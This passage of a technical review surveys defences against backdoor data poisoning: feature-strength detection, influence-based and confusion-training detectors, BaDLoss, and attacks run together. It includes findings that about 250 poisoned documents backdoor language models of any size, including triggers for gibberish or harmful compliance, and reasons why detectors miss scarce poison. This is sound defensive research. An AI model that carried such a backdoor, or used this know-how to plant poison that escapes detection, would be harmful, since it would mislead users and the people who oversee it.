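We can expect this because the attack has to work. The trigger has little effect without poison, so $g_\phi(0)$ is low, but $g_\phi(p)$ is high once all the poison is included. The strengths in between add up to $g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0)$, so some of them must be large. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the attacker's trigger instead.

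This reasoning has a gap, because the strength has to be large at one particular number of examples. Suppose there are 2,500 poisoned examples, of which the first 1,000 raise the margin from −5 to 5 and the rest add nothing. The strength is 0.01 per example at 750 examples and zero at 1,250. Something similar happened in one of the paper's eight experiments, where 5% of the data was poisoned. In networks trained on random halves of the data, the trigger had almost no strength, and ranking examples by strength gave an AUROC of 0.61. With subsets of 30%, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

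To estimate the strength of a feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks per experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that uses the list of training examples in a subset to predict the network's margin on that example. A feature is strong if, in the formulas for examples that have it, the other examples that have it get much larger weights than the rest of the data.

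They prove that, if the assumption holds and the linear formula is accurate enough, the set of examples with the greatest strength is exactly the poisoned set. The trigger must be stronger than every other feature by more than $2pC\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$, where $p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n$ is the size of the training set, $\varepsilon$ is the formula's mean squared error and $C$ is a constant. With 750 poisoned examples among 50,000, this is about 22,000 $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the poisoned examples together raise the margin by 10, each adds about 0.013, so with $C = 1$ the typical error would have to be below a millionth. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

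Finding the strongest set exactly is also computationally infeasible, so the defence uses a local search from many random starting points. It scores each example by how often the solutions include that example, and usually removes the highest-scoring 10%. The table shows how often retrained networks classified triggered images correctly.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
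|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Mislabelled, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Label-consistent, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Label-consistent, simpler version, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

(The rates for label-consistent poison are probably shares of the target class, since a tenth of CIFAR-10 would be the entire class.)

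The method worked in all eight settings but reduced clean accuracy from 86–87% to 83–85%. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them and did not require training 100,000 extra networks.

The experiments also show that poisoned examples can stand out and still be hard for a defender to find. In one setting, strength computed with knowledge of the poisoned set separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The search, which lacked this knowledge, reached only 0.74.

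### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Rare poison adds little variance to the data and so leaves a weak signal. Attackers apparently don't need more poison to target language models trained on larger datasets, so this signal can get weaker as datasets grow.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poison taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

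The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Suppose clean documents have the same average length. The last row of the table applies Tran and colleagues' condition for spectral signatures, which requires the squared gap between the means to be at least $6\sigma^2/e$ for a poisoned share $e$.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
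| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents | 7.1 million | 155 million |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Gap required | 414σ | 1,930σ |

At a poisoned share of 10%, a gap of 7.7σ satisfies the condition. Spectral signatures can succeed when the gap is smaller than the condition requires, but not when it falls short by factors like these.

Sampling noise is another obstacle. Suppose the gap is 5σ, and the defender knows its direction and the exact variance of clean documents along it. The poison raises the variance in that direction by 0.09% for the smallest model and 0.004% for the largest. If the data are normally distributed, chance alone typically changes the measured variance by 0.05% and 0.01% respectively, so in the largest dataset the poison's effect is about a third of the noise.

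A defender who knows the direction can do better by scoring each document separately. A cut-off halfway between the means catches 248 of the 250 poisoned documents, but it also flags about 960,000 clean ones in the largest dataset. A cut-off at 4.66σ flags only about 250 clean documents and still catches 158 poisoned ones. The 92 that remain are fewer than the 100 that were not enough to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. When poisoned documents are this scarce, the right direction is therefore much harder to find than to use. The calculation is too favourable to the defender, though, because web documents produce many more extreme scores than a normal distribution would.

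Narrowing the search also helps. The defender of an image classifier can use its labels to examine one class at a time, and the defender of a language model could examine only documents with unusual text, for example. If this filter kept all the poisoned documents but only one in a thousand documents overall, the poisoned share would rise to 0.16% and the required gap would fall to 61σ.

Image experiments show the same tendency on a smaller scale. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) plots representations of CIFAR-10 images. Poisoned and authentic images were harder to tell apart in these plots when 0.1% of the training set was poisoned than when 1% was.

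### Rare but authentic examples

The variance a small group adds doesn't depend on whether the group is poisoned or natural. If 5% of a class are dogs of an unusual breed, they add as much variance as 5% poison with the same gap from the rest of the class. They may also lie near a subspace of their own. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* points out that clustering a labelled class can reveal natural subgroups. A filter that treats the smaller cluster as poison would discard such a subgroup.

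The feature-strength assumption has the same weakness. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more picture of it quickly improves the network's accuracy on that breed.

Running detectors on data without poison shows how many false alarms they raise. In tests by Qi and colleagues, activation clustering flagged 3.5% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, SCAn 2.4% and SPECTRE 7.5%. On traffic signs, the figures were 7.1%, 2.1% and 3.1%. The spectral signatures method removes a preset number of images, which came to 15.0% of CIFAR-10 and 39.1% of the traffic signs.

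SCAn removes images only from classes it flags as suspicious, so even the small percentages can be a large share of one class. On CIFAR-10, 2.4% is 1,200 images, equal to almost a quarter of one class. After the removal, average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.8%, but the drop could be much larger for a rare subgroup.

These figures do not show which authentic images the detectors flagged, and CIFAR-10 lacks the subgroup labels needed to test whether rare subgroups were flagged most often. *RPP* tested the related case of rare classes, using handwritten digits with one large class and nine small ones, after a BadNets attack that moved images from the small classes into the large one. SCALE-UP, a detector that checks whether predictions survive amplified pixel values, flagged 17.5% of clean images when the large class was twice the size of the others and 84.3% when it was 100 times the size.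 Activation clustering instead missed more poisoned images as the imbalance grew. Its true positive rate fell from 61.8% to 31.5% over the same range, and to 0.1% when the large class was 200 times the size of the others.

*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) suggests searching for abnormal examples separately within each subgroup of each class, so examples of an unusual breed would be compared only with each other. The method also checks on clean validation data whether a proposed removal improves accuracy and fairness. But it requires a subgroup label for every example, and it targets poisoning that damages accuracy and fairness, not backdoors.

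### Influence in place of representations

*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) responds to these problems by looking for separation in each example's influence instead of its representation. An example's influence is its effect on the network's parameters. The paper applies existing detectors, or simple statistics, to these influences.

The usual estimate of influence starts from the gradient of the example's loss. For the last layer's weights, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

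$$(q - y)\,h^\top,$$

where $h$ is the representation, $q$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the label, written as a vector with a single 1. If a poisoned and an authentic example have the same label and the same $h$, they also have the same $q$, so their gradients are identical. Influence on the last layer alone would therefore be useless against poison that has merged completely with the target class, like Granziol's near-clones. Gradients for earlier layers also depend on the earlier representations, where the two groups may still differ. Influence on those layers could reveal a difference that the last representation has lost.

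Across eight attacks, the silhouette score was on average 122% higher for influences than for representations. On three datasets, using influences reduced the average attack success rate after the defence from 47.2% to 3.8%. The attack success rate is the more useful result for a defender. A relative gain in the silhouette score is hard to interpret without the starting value. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.11 is a gain of about 120%, but would leave the groups badly mixed.

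The new assumption is that poisoned and authentic examples affect the parameters differently. This still assumes that the two kinds of example can be separated, but images of cats in hats would have the same influence on the parameters whoever added the hats.

### Training that forces a difference

Qi and colleagues point out that the defender controls the training. Most detection methods train a network normally and rely on it to separate poisoned from authentic examples. The defender could instead choose a training procedure that makes the two kinds of example behave differently, even if the resulting network is useless for anything else.

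Their method, confusion training, starts from a network trained on the suspect data. At every step, it draws one batch from these data and another from a small trusted set, whose images it gives random wrong labels. It then minimises

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{\lambda},$$

where the two terms are the losses on the two batches and $\lambda$ is large enough for the wrong labels to dominate. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network cannot memorise them. Ordinary features stop being useful for predicting labels, but the trusted images contain no triggers, so the link between trigger and target class survives. After training, the method flags an example if the network still predicts its given label. Repeating the process on the examples with the lowest losses concentrates the poison further.

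The method assumes that a network can still learn the poison after it has lost the ordinary link between features and labels, and that the trusted images represent the clean data.

Qi and colleagues ran 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, with poisoning rates close to the minimum each attack needed to work. The table gives the number of attacks for which a detector flagged more than 80% of the poisoned examples.

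| Detector | CIFAR-10 (of 11) | Traffic signs (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 4 | 6 |
| Spectral signatures | 5 | 5 |
| SCAn | 8 | 5 |
| SPECTRE | 10 | 4 |
| Confusion training | 11 | 9 |

Confusion training flagged at least 94% of the poison in every case and at most 3.5% of clean images. The table also compares SCAn and SPECTRE, both of which were invented by other researchers. SPECTRE did better on CIFAR-10, and SCAn did slightly better on traffic signs. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to detect their own cover-image attack, but it found none of that attack's poison on CIFAR-10.

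The paper also proves that, for the same limit on false alarms, the best possible training procedure detects at least as much poison as ordinary training. This is true by definition, because ordinary training is one of the procedures being compared. The result does not guarantee anything about confusion training in particular.

The method's results depend on the network and the size of the trusted set. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed. The main experiments used 2,000 trusted images. With only 250, the method flagged up to 21.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and 12.5% when the training set contained no poison. The retrained networks were still about 92% accurate on average.

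Rare subgroups are especially at risk when the trusted set is small, because it may not include them. If a subgroup makes up 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 class, a trusted set of 2,000 images, or 200 per class, has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. With 250 images, or 25 per class, the chance is 88%. Confusion training might then leave the link between the subgroup's features and its label intact, as it does for a trigger, and flag the subgroup as poison.

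Some detectors also need the trusted set to be clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that a single poisoned example in the trusted set disabled a leading detector of poisoned data. Other detectors, such as SCAn, tolerate some contamination.

### Several attacks at once

Experiments usually test one attack at a time, but a dataset from the web could contain poison from several attackers. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) combined seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on traffic signs, each with a different target class. The attacks poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training images and about 10% of the traffic-sign images. The networks learned most of the backdoors and remained accurate on clean images. The table gives averages over the attacks after each defence.

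| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 91.8% | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 81.1% | 91.8% | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| Activation clustering | 83.2% | 91.8% | 88.8% | 97.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 46.4% | 90.8% | 80.8% | 96.6% |
| BaDLoss | 8.0% | 88.4% | 10.3% | 94.8% |

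One attack can also make another more effective. A single-pixel trigger on traffic signs worked on only 1% of images by itself, but on 93% in combination with the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that training on another trigger in the same corner made the network more sensitive to that part of the image.

They suggest that defences like Neural Cleanse fail because they compare each class with the median class, which may itself be a target. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets and where SCAn and PiDAn would have the same problem. But it does not explain the failure on traffic signs, where only six of 43 classes were targets.

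BaDLoss, a defence proposed by Alex and colleagues, assumes that networks learn poisoned examples at an unusual pace. It records each training example's loss over 30 passes through the data and compares this trajectory with those of 250 trusted images. It then discards the 40% of examples whose trajectories lie farthest from their nearest trusted ones. This distance measure allows for the fact that a network can learn poison either faster or more slowly than clean images. It can even learn the same attack slowly when there is little poison and quickly when there is more.

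Alex and colleagues present the slow learning of triggers as evidence against the assumption that triggers are the strongest features. But Khaddaj and colleagues measure how much one more poisoned example changes the trained network, not how quickly the network learns the trigger. A network could take many passes through the data to learn a trigger that has a large effect once training is finished.

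The comparison with other defences is uneven because BaDLoss removes far more data, with 40% of the images removed compared with 15% for spectral signatures. Removing 40% at random would still leave 60% of the poison, so much of BaDLoss's success must come from which images it chooses. But even if it found all the poison on CIFAR-10, it would also have discarded more than a third of the clean images. Alex and colleagues warn that images from small classes may be especially likely to be removed, because their losses are less stable.

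BaDLoss has no clear advantage when there is only one attack. On traffic signs, the average attack success rate was 32.7% with BaDLoss and 9.7% with Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss reduced average attack success to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%.
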